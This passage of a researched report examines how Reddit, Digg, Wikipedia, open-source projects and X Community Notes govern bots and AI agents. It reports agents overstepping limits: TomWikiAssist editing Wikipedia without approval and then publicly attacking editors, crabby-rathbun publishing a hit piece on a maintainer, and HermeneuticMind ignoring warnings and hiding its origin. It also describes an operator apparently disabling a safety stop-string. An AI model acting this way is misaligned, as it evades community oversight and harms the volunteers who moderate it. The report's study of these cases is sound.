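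Reddit asks users to prove that they are human only when something about their account suggests automation, such as unusually fast posting, and it may restrict accounts that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that the checks would at first use Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys stored on a person's device. Reddit was also considering World ID, a service that uses biometric scans, and would use government ID only where the law required it.

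As PPC Land explains, a passkey requires a physical action but does not show whether the same person is behind several accounts. Passkeys therefore make large bot farms more work to run, but they do not limit anyone to one account. World ID is meant to provide stronger proof, by showing that each account belongs to a different person.

The check also does not show who wrote a post. Reddit lets people use AI to write, although individual communities can set stricter rules. Novaknown argues that the policy would not have stopped researchers at the University of Zurich, who secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments on a Reddit debate forum over about four months. Each account had a researcher behind it. The argument is convincing for passkeys, which one researcher could use for many accounts. A check that limited each person to one account would have made the experiment harder, but only if Reddit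 had found the accounts suspicious.

Reddit said it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, which PPC Land clarified in a correction was a long-standing rate, not a new crackdown. At the price Novaknown found for new accounts, replacing them all would cost operators about $9,300 a day in total. The number of removals also does not show how many bots remain. A rare clue comes from 2018, when Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Reddit said routine moderation had already removed 145 of the 282 accounts that had earned any karma, its measure of reputation. That is about half, and language models have since made bots more convincing.

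In July 2026, Reddit announced that it would use AI to reduce the spread of AI-made false content, according to Ubergizmo's *Reddit Uses AI To Combat AI-Generated Fake Content* (2026). In late October it told shareholders that it would test a login-only version of the site in some markets outside the United States. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* reports that Reddit wanted more relevant content and better-targeted advertising. Because an account costs 9 cents, requiring a login would do little to exclude bots.

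### Why the relaunched Digg closed

Digg, a site where users vote on links, was a rival to Reddit in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit's co-founder, Alexis Ohanian, bought it back and opened a new version to the public in January 2026, after a private trial with 67,000 users. They expected bots and, according to Clubic's *Digg renaît de ses cendres et veut concurrencer Reddit*, planned to gather many small signals of trust instead of relying on one strict check. A community for owners of the Oura smart ring, for example, might use zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that members owned one. Digg's mobile app might also detect that several users were at the same in-person meeting.

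The site closed two months later. Chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote in a letter, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, that spammers had arrived within hours, after noticing that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but "none of it was enough", and Digg could no longer trust that its votes and comments were real.

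A small site could attract so many bots partly because spammers wanted links that would raise a business's position in Google's results. Such a link may be worth far more than an account costs, even on a site with few readers. A new community with an old, well-ranked web address should therefore expect attacks before it has enough members to help moderate.

Besides bots, Mezzell blamed Digg's failure to find a market against established platforms, according to NDTV's *A Year After Announcing Comeback, Digg Cuts Jobs*. His letter also does not list which of the planned trust signals Digg had put into use, so the closure does not prove that those signals fail.

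Digg returned in May 2026 as a site that collects news about AI, with Rose as chief executive. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the site follows 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media, chosen based on their connections on X. Rose did not explain how the new site would keep bots out. A fixed list of sources prevents newly created accounts from gaining influence, but it also shuts out newcomers with something useful to say.

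### What identity checks cost people

Members usually have to do or disclose more to give stronger proof that they are human. A tenant may not describe an illegal eviction if her landlord could discover her name. Huffman promised that outside verification services would not reveal users' identities to Reddit or their Reddit activity to anyone else. Several users still told him that they would leave if Reddit made ID checks compulsory, according to PPC Land. People do not always carry out such threats, but those with the most to hide from a landlord or employer may be the least likely to complain in public.

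Checks can exclude people who lack the right device or document, and people whom software mistakes for bots. Reddit had 23.4 million logged-in users a day in the United States in the third quarter of 2026. If its system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 23,400 people would have to prove they were human. One user said she had lost an Instagram account this way and could not recover it even by sending videos of herself. Hostile users might also report people with unpopular opinions to trigger checks, and Huffman's post did not set out safeguards against this. A community that uses checks should therefore let people appeal to a human reviewer and offer more than one way to pass.

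People can also lend or sell verified accounts to agent operators. A limit of one account per person would not prevent this, but it would raise the price. If people charged $20 each for the use of their accounts, the landlord's 81 votes would cost $1,620 instead of $7.53. With passkeys alone, one helper could verify all 81 accounts.

An account lent to an agent is hard to distinguish from one whose owner uses an agent legitimately, perhaps because of a disability or limited English. The forum could hold the verified person responsible for whatever the account posts, rather than try to establish who typed each sentence. This would discourage lending, since someone whose only account was banned could not open another.

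It would make sense for the tenants' forum to let people read and post under a pseudonym, and to ask for proof of personhood only when they vote on the guide. Agents would need an identifier and a named operator from the start. Some undeclared agents would still get in, but each would have less influence.

### Which remedies suit a population of agents only?

In a community made up only of agents, proof of personhood could at most show that an agent's operator is a person, and many legitimate operators are companies. Labeling members as automated would also add no information. Labeling each agent with the model it runs on would be more useful, because agents that run on the same model can share errors.

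Proof of a responsible operator still works in a marketplace for agents, which can demand an identifier, look up the operator in a registry and hold a deposit against damage. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a service that deals only with agents can refuse any visitor without an identifier, while a service that also deals with other visitors has more difficulty. On the tenants' forum, for example, a visitor without an identifier might be a tenant.

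Operators can also have false identities. If the shared computing quota is capped per operator, an operator can double its allowance by setting up a second company. To prevent this, the registry would have to record who controls each company, and the cap would have to apply to all of an owner's companies combined.

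## How have Wikipedia and open-source projects governed bots?

English Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and its volunteers have developed detailed rules about who may run one. The rules suited small programs that each did one job. In March 2026, volunteers had to apply them to an AI agent that picked its own topics and wrote whole articles.

### From application to approval

As of 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy requires an editor who runs a bot, such as one that adds missing dates to "citation needed" tags, to give it a separate account linked to their own. The bot account's name usually ends in "Bot". The editor may stay pseudonymous but is responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage. Readers can therefore see whom to contact about a bot, whereas Reddit's label shows them only that software runs an account.

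Dana then files a request, stating exactly what the bot will do, how fast it will run and where editors agreed the task is worth doing. The Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with programming experience, examines the request, and anyone else may comment. A member usually authorises a short trial, during which Dana checks the edits and fixes mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task and another volunteer gives the account a bot flag. The flag hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so that people watching the list aren't overwhelmed. Fewer people then look at each edit, which is one reason the policy requires so much scrutiny beforehand.

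Approval for a Wikipedia bot covers one task, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence. Someone who drives without one can get into trouble even if they drive well, and having one does not entitle them to speed. Without special permission, a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute.

If the bot goes wrong, editors contact Dana first, in keeping with Ostrom's recommendation to start with a small response. For a serious problem, they can press the stop button that many bots have on their user page, and any administrator can block the account. Editors can also ask for the bot to be re-examined, after which it may face new conditions or lose its approval. The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over Dana herself, so complaints about her conduct go through the ordinary dispute process.

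### Where approval fell short

A trial can show that a bot works without showing that people want it. In the early days of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, an editor named Hagerman won approval for a bot that added missing signatures to comments. According to reframe[Tech], a German technology-policy project, HagermanBot worked as intended but annoyed editors who did not want a program telling them how to sign their remarks. In *Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*, an old discussion page, one editor complained that a trial of 50 edits or two days tested only a bot's technical merits. The editor added that most people noticed a bot only when it did something they disliked, and by then it had full approval.

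How a bot communicates also affects whether people accept it. Researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology who surveyed Wikipedia's bots found that editors tolerated criticism and even deletions from bots that were polite and explained their reasons clearly.

Wikipedia also had to vet the people who approve bots. According to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), in Wikipedia's newspaper The Signpost, an editor tried to abolish the Bot Approvals Group in 2007, calling it a self-enforcing bureaucracy. The group survived, and Wikipedia tried letting anyone with the right experience join. That ended in February 2008, after a self-nominated member hurriedly approved a bot that broke the policy. Candidates now go through a seven-day public discussion.

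### Did the bots fight one another?

Approving bots one at a time doesn't show how they will behave together. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's change, in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. Over those ten years, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a person reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia.

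Bots make far more edits than most people, so a higher revert count does not by itself mean that they conflict more. Geiger and Halfaker raised a more serious objection in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). They repeated the analysis but also read the edits in context, and concluded that most of the reverts were routine maintenance. For example, if the title "NYC" sends readers to an article called "New York" and editors rename that article "New York City", a bot updates the link. If the editors later restore the old name, a second bot changes the link back. This counts as a revert even though both bots worked correctly and the disagreement was between the editors.

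Geiger and Halfaker have the better argument, because a count of reverts cannot show whether anyone wanted the earlier edit to stay. A marketplace or forum that monitors agents should also check whether a reversal reflects a disagreement, since a rule that opens a case whenever one agent undoes another's work could mostly penalize maintenance. The two studies are less informative about agents that write prose, because most of the bots they examined had narrow and predictable tasks.

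### TomWikiAssist, an agent that never applied

TomWikiAssist was an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude model and the OpenClaw framework. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, describes how the agent edited Wikipedia pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles. Volunteers who check new pages recognised the style of a language model. When they challenged TomWikiAssist, it admitted to being an AI agent. Administrator Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked it for running without approval.

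Press reports disagree about how long the agent was writing before anyone noticed. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* says it was weeks. But IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) and The Wikipedian both say the agent started in the first week of March, and The Wikipedian says volunteers flagged it on March 6. *Being Flagged* (2026), a post on the agent's blog dated March 7, says the first warning came "today". Time zones could explain the one-day difference. A second post, *The Interrogation* (2026), dated March 12, describes the block. The agent was therefore blocked at least eight days before Wikipedia adopted its stricter guideline on March 20, so it cannot have been blocked under that rule.

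In *The Interrogation*, the agent accepted that the block was fair but objected to what came next. Lebleu asked whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. It replied that he had set a general direction, but that it had chosen the articles and he had not reviewed them. Another editor asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, although the bot policy requires only a link to the operator's Wikipedia account.

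Editors also tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude. According to The Wikipedian, the agent stopped posting the first time but not the second, and an editor found signs in its public code that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. The agent denied that the string affected it. A stop signal that the operator can disable is a poor substitute for a block, which Wikipedia enforces itself. Attackers also plant text to control other people's agents, and if moderators did so routinely, operators would have good reason to make their agents ignore moderators' messages.

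The agent then posted complaints about editors' conduct on its talk page, its account's discussion page. It said that an editor had called it a "clanker" (a slur for robots), that the string of characters was harassment, and that the questions about its operator were an attack on a private person. The block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked uninvolved editors to file one for it. An administrator removed its access to the talk page, where blocked accounts can usually still write, and the agent continued posting on its blog and on Moltbook.

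A person may have approved the blog posts, which news coverage treated as an AI's angry outburst. Under the published workflow of tom-assistant, the agent's name on GitHub, a post must wait at least 24 hours and the operator must review it before it goes up. If the operator followed that rule, he checked the complaints more carefully than he checked the encyclopedia articles. IBTimes UK identified him as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. In an interview listed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he was surprised by how upset some people became.

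The agent was only partly right when it argued in *The Interrogation* that Wikipedia's policies had no place for something between a bot and a person. The bot policy makes the operator responsible for a bot's edits, with no exception for a bot that chooses its own topics. Operators also should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot, so Jacobs should have replied instead of the agent. The gap was in enforcement. The policy is designed for operators who are editors in good standing and would lose something if the community stopped trusting them, but an operator from outside Wikipedia can carry on after losing the agent's account.

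An application would almost certainly have failed, because writing about whatever interests the agent is not a defined task. The bot policy also bars unsupervised bots from most changes that require judgement about context, including spelling corrections.

### The guideline of March 20

A narrower guideline, adopted on November 24, 2025, already told editors not to use language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). It covered the agent's new articles but not its changes to existing ones. Lebleu proposed a replacement with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for machine-written text. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lebleu had doubted a strict rule could pass because editors were divided, but found that cautious optimism was giving way to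 worry.

Wikipedia's new guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). According to Quartz, they may also use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough.

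Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. Adair's "more than 40 editors" fits either figure, and a few late votes would explain the difference. The margin was overwhelming either way, though the few dozen people who voted are a tiny part of Wikipedia's community.

Lebleu's main argument was that an agent can work around the clock and do more damage than a person with a chatbot. But the guideline applies equally to someone who pastes in one generated paragraph a year, and the better argument for applying it to that person is accuracy. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that detection software flagged 178 of 3,078 articles from the organisation's training programmes as AI-written. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained a plausible sentence that cited a real source but was not supported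 by it.

The exceptions will be hard to police, because usually only the editor knows what the model added. Information Age noted that the guideline did not say how volunteers would enforce it. Since September 24, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste in text that carries hidden traces of a chatbot. The warning may catch careless people, but it misses agents that submit edits directly to the site instead of pasting text into the editor.

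### Open-source maintainers and the cost of review

In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change to the code, but a maintainer normally has to accept it before it takes effect. On Wikipedia, most edits appear at once and volunteers check them later. A bad contribution is therefore less likely to get into an open-source project, but reviewing it still takes a maintainer's time.

Bug reports can take maintainers just as much time. The developer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), says many reports filed against Pi, an open-source coding agent, begin with a real problem that someone has seen. A language model then rewrites the report, adding confident guesses about the cause and fixes that may concern the wrong code. Ronacher now wants only the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error message. Reports in this format are quicker to check,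 and he doesn't need to detect AI to enforce it. A model could still invent the error message, but running the command would often expose that.

Other projects have removed the incentive to send bad reports. Curl, a popular tool for transferring data, used to pay people who found security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the share of reports that proved genuine had fallen from more than 15 per cent in earlier years to less than 5 per cent in 2025. Stenberg blamed AI-written reports for part of the decline and ended the payments in January 2026. These figures don't measure the effect of ending the payments, which also took a reward away from honest researchers.

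Maintainers who reject an agent's contribution can also face public attacks. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project required a person who understood the change to vouch for it. The agent then published a post attacking him by name, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). At least one operator learned from the dispute, since TomWikiAssist's publishing workflow cites it as a reason for its waiting period. However, the waiting period didn't prevent another round of public complaints.

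One proposal is for each project to publish a manifest, a file listing what agents may do there. A manifest might let agents report faults in Ronacher's format, keep them away from easy tasks reserved for newcomers, limit each operator to two open proposals and require the name of a person who will answer questions. This would help well-meaning operators, who can't be expected to know every project's customs, but others could ignore the manifest unless its rules were enforced. The site that hosts the code could enforce the limit by refusing a third proposal, but no program can confirm that the named person understands the change.

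### Which controls still fit?

The older controls depended on conditions that people rarely had to state, because ordinary bots met them.

| Control | What it relied on | Do general-purpose agents meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Few bots, each with a task that volunteers could define and debate | Only if the operator restricts the agent to such a task |
| Trial run | A program that does the same thing after the trial as during it | Rarely, because topics vary and the operator can change the model |
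| Rate limit | Speed as the main danger | Partly, because a slow agent can still make work for reviewers |
| Easy reversal | Mistakes that are alike and easy to see | Often not, because each false claim needs its own check |
| Named operator | An operator who comes forward and values their standing | Only if the operator chooses to |

A limit of 20 edits a minute allows 28,800 edits a day, which may be harmless if every edit adds a date to a tag. An agent that writes one article an hour stays far below that limit, but it creates 12 hours of work a day if a volunteer needs 30 minutes to check each article's sources.

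Reversal has the same weakness. If Dana's bot inserts the wrong date 500 times, anyone who spots the pattern can undo all 500 edits together. With generated articles, someone has to open the sources first. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 flagged articles. In August 2025, Wikipedia let administrators delete AI-written articles that meet certain criteria without the usual discussion, though deciding what to delete still takes time. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that deleting bogus content has to be as quick as generating it.

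Naming an operator works only for agents that identify themselves. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through household internet addresses that made it harder to trace. According to ForkLog, Lebleu has said that other agents have a reason to hide because disclosure leads to a ban. A community that wants agents to identify themselves therefore has to allow them some activities.

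When editors don't disclose AI use, volunteers must judge by style. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing cites a finding that heavy users of language models classify articles correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably tagged one by mistake. That holds only if about half of the pages are AI-written. Suppose 60 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, which is close to the share that Wiki Education's software flagged. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time about both AI-written and human-written articles would catch 54 of the 60 but also tag 94 of the 940 written by people. Nearly two-thirds of the accusations would be false, so accused editors need a way to respond before anyone deletes their work.

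Wikipedia could offer agents a narrower role than editing. AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* reports that co-founder Jimmy Wales would not let AI edit directly, but said agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss. The Bot Approvals Group could review a task like that. Wikipedia should then limit alerts to what its volunteers can check. If they can check 40 a day, all the agents together should send no more than 40. Operators would have to share that limit, so Wikipedia would still need to know who runs each agent.

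## What happens when agents write and people decide?

Wikipedia bars language models from writing its articles, but X lets AI accounts write for Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short, sourced corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's work. When X opened note-writing to AI accounts in 2025, it kept the rating for people and described the arrangement as "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). Within a year, AI accounts were writing more than half of the notes that X displayed.

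### From request to display

Suppose someone posts a 2019 photograph of a flooded railway station on X and says it is from this morning. A reader can press a button to request a note, or ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. Either action can put the post into a feed that AI writers search. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, describe this process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 the largest feed received about 24,400 posts a day, and a single question to Grok could be enough to add a post. The smallest received about 430 a day, all with several formal requests. Its posts were more likely to need a note, but the typical one was already ten hours old.

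A new AI writer must first pass a test on 50 notes. Software checks that at least 95 per cent of the notes have working links and that at least 98 per cent are not abusive. A model also predicts whether raters would find that the notes address the claim without giving an opinion. Of 65 accounts that started the test, 32 went on to publish notes for people to rate.

After that, the number of notes an account may submit depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that raters found helpful, minus the number they rejected, divided by all its recent notes that received enough attention to count. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. People's notes have a hit rate of about 1.4 per cent, which would limit an established AI account to five notes a day. Wikipedia's trial edits show how a bot behaves before approval, whereas this quota continues to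 change afterwards, so it soon shrinks if an operator switches to a worse model.

Raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X displays it under the post and at least five before X marks it as not helpful. Most notes never reach either status, and only contributors to the programme can see those notes.

### How the scorer looks for agreement

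X does not simply count votes. It uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours content approved by raters who usually disagree. As *Community Notes by X* explains, the algorithm records "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1, and then models each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general mean of all ratings, *i*ᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ. It is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The software picks the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave, and *i*ₙ becomes the note's score. Raters don't have to tell X their politics, because the software infers the viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. Li and Bakker (2026) say in *AI Fact-Checking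 in the Wild* that these viewpoints align closely with left and right in practice.

Suppose ten equally lenient people rate two notes, and *μ* is 0.2. Eight raters have a viewpoint of −1 (left) and two have a viewpoint of +1 (right). Note A calls a politician a liar. All eight raters on the left find it helpful and both on the right find it unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.8. Note B gives the official figure with a link. On each side, half the raters find it helpful and half somewhat helpful, so its average is 0.75, and a ranking by simple average would put it below A.

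The bridging algorithm reverses the order. For A, the equations are 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1 for the left and 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0 for the right, which give *f*ₙ = −0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.3. For B, both sides average 0.75, so *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.55. With a display threshold of 0.40, a value X has used, B appears under the post and A does not. Another 800 approving ratings from the left would leave A's score at 0.3. This makes a simple Sybil attack less useful, since the attacker also needs accounts that seem to hold the opposite view. But an attacker could build such accounts by spending a few months rating other notes as someone with that view would.

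The real scorer adds corrections that this example ignores. One pulls every score towards zero with the same force, however many ratings the note has, so notes with few ratings score low. Suppose the pull is as strong as five extra people giving an average rating, and half the raters come from each side. A note that would otherwise score 0.55 then scores 0.37 after ten ratings and 0.50 after fifty. A good note can therefore stay hidden just because few people have rated it.

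### Do raters prefer notes by AI?

The broadest comparison of AI and human notes is *AI Writers on Community Notes*, in which the think tank R Street analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, or 7.4 per cent. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters approved 88.8 per cent of those by AI and 68.5 per cent of those by people.

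Li and Bakker ran a closer test by building an AI writer and entering it in the programme from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The difference was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

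Yet X displayed a smaller share of these AI notes (13.1 per cent) than of the human ones (18.0 per cent). The AI writer could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the scorer gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 compared with 0.18).

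These results suggest that R Street's comparison overstates AI writers' advantage. The human notes in the field study were written on posts that users had already flagged, and X displayed them about twice as often as human notes in general. AI writers can only work on flagged posts, while people can write about any post, including obscure ones that few raters will see. Some of the AI accounts' advantage therefore probably comes from the posts they cover. Raters seem to like AI notes at least as much as human ones, and somewhat more when they judge the two side by side.

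The most common complaint about AI notes is that they aren't needed. In R Street's data, raters gave this reason in 50.6 per cent of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4 per cent for human notes. One AI note gave the correct origin of a character in a meme but treated the post as serious when it was a joke. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in their own AI note writer.

Neither study independently checked whether the notes were true. When raters in the field study criticised a note, they called it incorrect about as often when AI wrote it (24.0 per cent) as when a person did (22.6 per cent). AI notes also cited more reputable sources than human notes did, though a reputable source may not support the claim it is cited for.

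### Why the published shares differ

Reported figures for the AI share of Community Notes range from 7 per cent to more than half. They cover different months, and some include all the notes that AI accounts wrote while others include only those that X displayed.

| Period | AI share of notes written | AI share of notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Early February 2026 | Not given | 22.9% |
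| March 2026 | 12.7% | Not given |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Not given | 50.3%, from eight accounts |
| June 2026 | 41%, from X's own bot | 52%, from X's own bot |

The figures for the whole seven months and for March come from R Street. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported the February figure in *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* and the May figure in a later article. The June figures come from Miller and colleagues.

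The figures are fairly consistent. If AI accounts write 12.7 per cent of notes, and X displays 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones, then about 23 per cent of displayed notes are written by AI. That is close to the share Indicator's tracker showed in February. R Street's seven-month average is low because it includes September 2025, when AI accounts wrote only 93 notes. The jump after March reflects real growth, much of it from the Community Writer, a bot built by the Community Notes team. The bot uses several accounts, so some of the eight AI accounts that Indicator counted in May may well have belonged to X.

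### Notes that people and AI write together

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which a contributor's request prompts an AI to draft a note that other contributors rate and suggest ways to improve (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only requests from contributors with a strong writing record start the process. The software then determines whether the suggestions justify a new version. It readily replaces unhelpful drafts but rarely helpful ones, and it locks a note after two weeks without changes.

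People therefore still decide whether X displays the note, but not what it says. Using a model to compare successive versions, De and colleagues estimated that the software adopted 37.7 per cent of suggestions criticising a source and 1.2 per cent of those expressing a value judgement. About one suggestion in twenty objected to using AI for notes at all, and the software almost never acted on these. It probably could not have, because these objections concern how the programme should work, and the form gives people no way to vote on that.

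By May 5 the system had produced 19,146 versions of collaborative notes on 10,600 posts. Raters scored the last version of a note higher on average than the first, but only 1.8 per cent of versions reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of notes by people alone. Counting versions makes the result look somewhat worse than it is, because one post can have several failed drafts. Still, at most about 3 per cent of the posts got a helpful collaborative note.

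A shortage of raters explains much of the failure. The typical collaborative note attracted five raters across all its versions, half the number a note generally needs for display. Only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, which started with no ratings. De and colleagues propose carrying ratings forward and reminding earlier raters to return. Revising less often would also give each version more time to gather ratings. The notes also went mostly to posts that had no other notes, and those posts may have been harder to correct or less widely seen.

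### Speed and coverage

Notes used to arrive late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reported a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, although posts get most of their views and shares in the first hours. AI writers help mainly by starting sooner. R Street found that, once written, notes by AI and by people both took about six hours to get a verdict. By June 2026, when a post had notes from both the Community Writer and someone else, the Community Writer's came first 60 per cent of the time.

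AI writers also increase the number of posts that get notes. In June, 42 per cent of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI, and 30 per cent had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI notes, found them helpful and chose not to write their own. That may be true of some people, but others may never have seen the post, or might have written a note if the AI had not written one first.

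### Are volunteers leaving?

R Street found no sign of displacement up to March 2026, as people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. But later figures suggest that by September the number of displayed notes by people had fallen by more than a tenth in a year. Miller and colleagues report that X was then displaying 86 per cent more notes a day than before AI writers joined. If the Community Writer still produced 52 per cent of them, as in June, everyone else, including other AI accounts, supplied about 89 notes for every 100 that people had supplied a year earlier. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months.

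The fall could mean that people write fewer notes, or that they write as many but find a bot's note already in place, which could discourage them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that researchers know little about why volunteers write notes when X displays only about one in ten. Grok, a rival service, may also draw people away. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* reports that users tagged Grok to check other people's posts more than 447,000 times between March and September 2025.

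Losing human writers would also weaken the AI notes. People know about local events and in-jokes that a web search misses, and contributors normally learn to rate and write in the same community. AI writers rely heavily on Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers as sources. 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) saw AI writers as a support for their work rather than a replacement.

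### What happens to the raters' time?

AI can keep writing notes indefinitely, but people still have to rate each one. R Street estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, at a minute and a half per rating. They spent about 6,900 of those hours rating notes as unnecessary.

R Street nevertheless considers AI notes the better use of raters' time, because they took 304 ratings for each displayed note, compared with 908 for human notes. The comparison overstates the difference in effort, since a note can keep collecting ratings after X displays it. A human note on a famous post may have thousands more than it needed. R Street also estimates that if raters reached 7,040 neglected AI notes, X could display about 6,200 more. That assumes the neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, but raters may have skipped many because they were pointless.

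X's own bot limits its use of ratings more directly. Before submitting a note, it drops posts that seem unlikely to get a helpful note and has other models reject weak drafts. After submission, it checks the ratings every minute and deletes a note that a model predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June the bot produced 52 per cent of displayed notes while using 22 per cent of all ratings. As a result, software now determines much of what people get to vote on. On the largest feed, the bot's first filter discarded 83 per cent of posts, including some that people later wrote helpful notes on.

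### Who controls the writers?

By mid-November 2025, an AI account was the most prolific contributor to Community Notes, with 1,143 notes in eleven weeks (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). By June 2026, one organisation ran the scorer, the feeds, the quotas and the most prolific writer. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and must earn its quota like any other AI account. They have published its code and prompts, and X publishes the ratings, so outsiders can check far more than most platforms allow. But outsiders cannot tell from published code what a specially trained model has learned.

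The bridging algorithm gives some protection against slanted notes but very little against bias in which posts get notes. Suppose an operator's bot corrects false posts by one party's politicians and ignores equally false posts by the other's. Each note is accurate, and raters on both sides may approve every one, yet readers see only one party being corrected. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the posts a bot wrote about with the posts it saw and skipped. X could require every large AI writer to publish a record of both. Dependence on a bot is also a risk, because if X switched off its own bot tomorrow, about half of the displayed notes would stop, and the volunteers who had drifted away might not return.

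AI writers also learn to write what raters approve. The Community Writer uses a version of Grok trained on what people previously found helpful, and it shows another model its 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures to avoid repeating mistakes. Raters reward good sources and neutral wording, so much of this is useful, but it also teaches the bot to write notes that look trustworthy to a volunteer who spends a minute and a half on them. The bot has one check aimed at accuracy, in which a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. A good outside test would have experts check a random sample of displayed notes each year, without knowing who wrote them, to see whether approval becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy.

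Human control over which notes are displayed does not help much if people treat drafts as findings. Even a note that raters do not approve can then do harm. In October 2025, a draft note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never displayed the note to the public, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

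### When AI applies the rules to people

Some platforms are trying the reverse, with people writing the rules and AI enforcing them. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, examine the simplest version, in which a community puts its rules into a prompt and a language model applies them to each post. This appeals to forums with few volunteers because they can change a rule just by writing a new sentence.

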